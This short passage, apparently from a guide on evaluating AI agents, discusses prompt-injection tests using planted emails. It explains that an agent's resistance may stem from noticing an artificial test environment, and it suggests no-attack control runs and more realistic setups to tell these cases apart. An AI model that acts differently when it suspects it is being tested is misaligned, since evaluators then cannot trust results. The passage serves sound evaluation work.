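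When an agent resists planted text, what the result shows depends on what made the agent suspicious. If the planted email itself looked like an attack, the agent would probably distrust a similar email in real use, so its resistance is genuine. If the clue was an inbox with only a dozen messages or an obviously invented company, a real user's agent would not have that clue and might not resist.

A developer can separate these cases by running the same tasks with no attack and counting how often the agent's reasoning mentions being tested. Any suspicion in those runs must come from the environment. An outsider who can't read the reasoning can plant the same text in a more realistic copy of the environment and see whether the success rate changes.
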